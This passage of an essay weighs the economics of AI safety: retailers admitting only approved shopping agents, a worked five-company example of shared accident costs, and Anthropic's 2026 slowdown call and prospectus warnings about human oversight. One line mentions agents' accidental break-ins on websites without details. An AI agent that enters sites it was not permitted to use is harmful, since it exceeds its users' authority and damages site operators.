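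The blocks don't seem to be a response to the summer's accidental break-ins. If they were, the companies would probably have excluded the suppliers responsible, but Target's list of approved agents includes OpenAI's, and the restaurant-booking service Resy allows ChatGPT and Claude.

Even so, sites that block agents could make some forms of control more valuable. eBay's ban covers agents that can place orders without a person's confirmation, so an approval step may help a supplier get permission. Chris Canal, who runs the AI safety evaluator EquiStamp, pointed out that agents can do fewer useful things when companies block them. Suppose a shopping agent is worth $12 a month to its user, and half of that value comes from sites that admit only approved agents. A supplier could add controls whose inconvenience lowers the agent's value by less than $6 a month and still offer a better product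 than an agent those sites reject.

Only controls that a website's operator can recognise and cares about bring this benefit. A misuse classifier for biological weapons, for example, wouldn't help a shopping agent gain access to a retailer's site. A supplier may also be able to gain access by paying a fee or signing a deal instead, as Meta did with Walmart and Best Buy.

### Why one company's accident hurts the others

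Boston 25 News reported that Anthropic warns investors an accident at another AI company could damage Anthropic's business. The damage can spread because most people can't tell one company's safeguards from another's. Lawmakers are also likely to respond with rules for every company, not only the one at fault.

A company has less reason to pay for safety when other companies bear part of the damage from its accidents. Suppose five AI companies each have a 10 percent chance of a serious accident each year, and every accident costs each of the five $1 billion. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year would cut one company's chance of causing an accident to 1 percent. It would save that company an average of $90 million a year, less than the safeguard costs, even though it would save the five companies $450 million in total.

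| Companies with the safeguard | Expected accidents per year | Company A's expected loss | A's loss plus its safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.50 | $500 million | $500 million |
| **Only A** | 0.41 | $410 million | $610 million |
| **All five** | 0.05 | $50 million | $250 million |

If company A buys the safeguard alone, it pays $200 million to save itself $90 million. The other four companies save a combined $360 million without paying anything. If all five buy it, each ends up $250 million better off than if none did.

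The result changes if the company at fault loses much more than the rest. If an accident cost that company $3 billion, A's safeguard would save it $270 million a year from its own accidents alone, so it would pay for the safeguard whatever the others did. This is why it matters that customers did not visibly react to the Hugging Face break-in, since careful companies gain nothing from their better record if customers don't leave the rival that had the accident.

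Shared damage does give A a reason to care about its rivals' safety. Having any one of them adopt the safeguard would be worth up to $90 million a year to A. A could share its safety research, support regulation, or ask its rivals to agree on common limits.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wanted outside evaluators placed inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. President Trump called such concerns "a hoax", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*.

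Ten days later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. It said the call concerned models able to fully automate AI research, which it expected companies could soon train, rather than models already on sale. The distinction is coherent, but it also let Anthropic keep competing in the meantime.

In its prospectus, published in October, Anthropic writes that building trustworthy AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". But it also warns, in a passage quoted by TechCentral.ie, that its safety measures could let less constrained rivals improve their models faster. Dagens PS reports that in the draft, Anthropic says safety work takes a lot of resources and has uncertain returns.

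According to thezvi's close reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Thezvi also concludes that Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop" and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, "closing the loop" refers to a future stage at which AI agents can build and train new models.

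Anthropic set a limit on this plan when it amended the prospectus on November 2. It said it doesn't expect to be able to let Claude develop leading models safely without substantial human oversight, as reported in *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*. It also admitted that it had not foreseen earlier accelerations in its own development.

These statements describe a hard choice between human oversight and speed. Oversight takes time, and if a rival removes people from the process, Anthropic could fall behind for the reason it gives investors. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors to fund a race towards greater autonomy, even though it admits that safety may not keep up.

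### Why a slower pace is different from a safeguard

Anthropic asks its rivals to slow down together with it. If slowing down alone were profitable, it could do that and wait for them to copy it. Its request is therefore good evidence against the broad claim that the market rewards every kind of restraint.

But some safeguards can pay even if a slower pace doesn't. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, written in July, argues that customers pay for visible safety, while Anthropic has removed its obligation to pause. It cites a prediction market on whether Anthropic's safety policy would ever lead it to pause. The estimated chance fell with each revision of the policy, from about a third to about 2 percent.

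The economics of new models explain much of the difference. A log or an approval step improves a product that customers can already buy, while a pause delays the next one. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic paused for six months, it wouldn't lose all of that revenue, because many customers would keep using the older models. But many of its largest customers have no long contracts and could leave quickly.

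Suppose a company earns $5 billion a month and stops releasing models while its rivals continue. If it loses 5 percent of its remaining revenue each month, it earns about $3.7 billion in the sixth month. If every company stops, customers have no newer model to move to, so the loss could be much smaller.

Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of sales at the rate of early 2026. It must make these payments however well the business does, so even a coordinated slowdown could be expensive if it reduced the growth Anthropic needs to cover them. AI shares fell sharply after Amodei's call, which suggests investors expected a slowdown to reduce profits. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded at the time, so the fall doesn't show how investors expected a slowdown to affect either company.

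Those who call for coordination may therefore believe that restraint would pay if everyone practised it, as in the example of the five companies, but they may also have less admirable motives. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of that September's warnings about AI might be "PR and marketing" before the companies sold shares.

A company's proposed terms help somewhat in judging its motives. According to Finance.ua's *Anthropic закликала до глобальної паузи в розвитку ШІ*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in June that a real slowdown would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop on equal terms, with a way to verify that the others had stopped. Those terms would bind Anthropic too, although a freeze benefits whichever company is ahead when it begins. Anthropic was having a difficult quarter when Amodei made his call, so it is less likely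 that the company was simply trying to protect its lead. But it was also ten days from releasing Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available.
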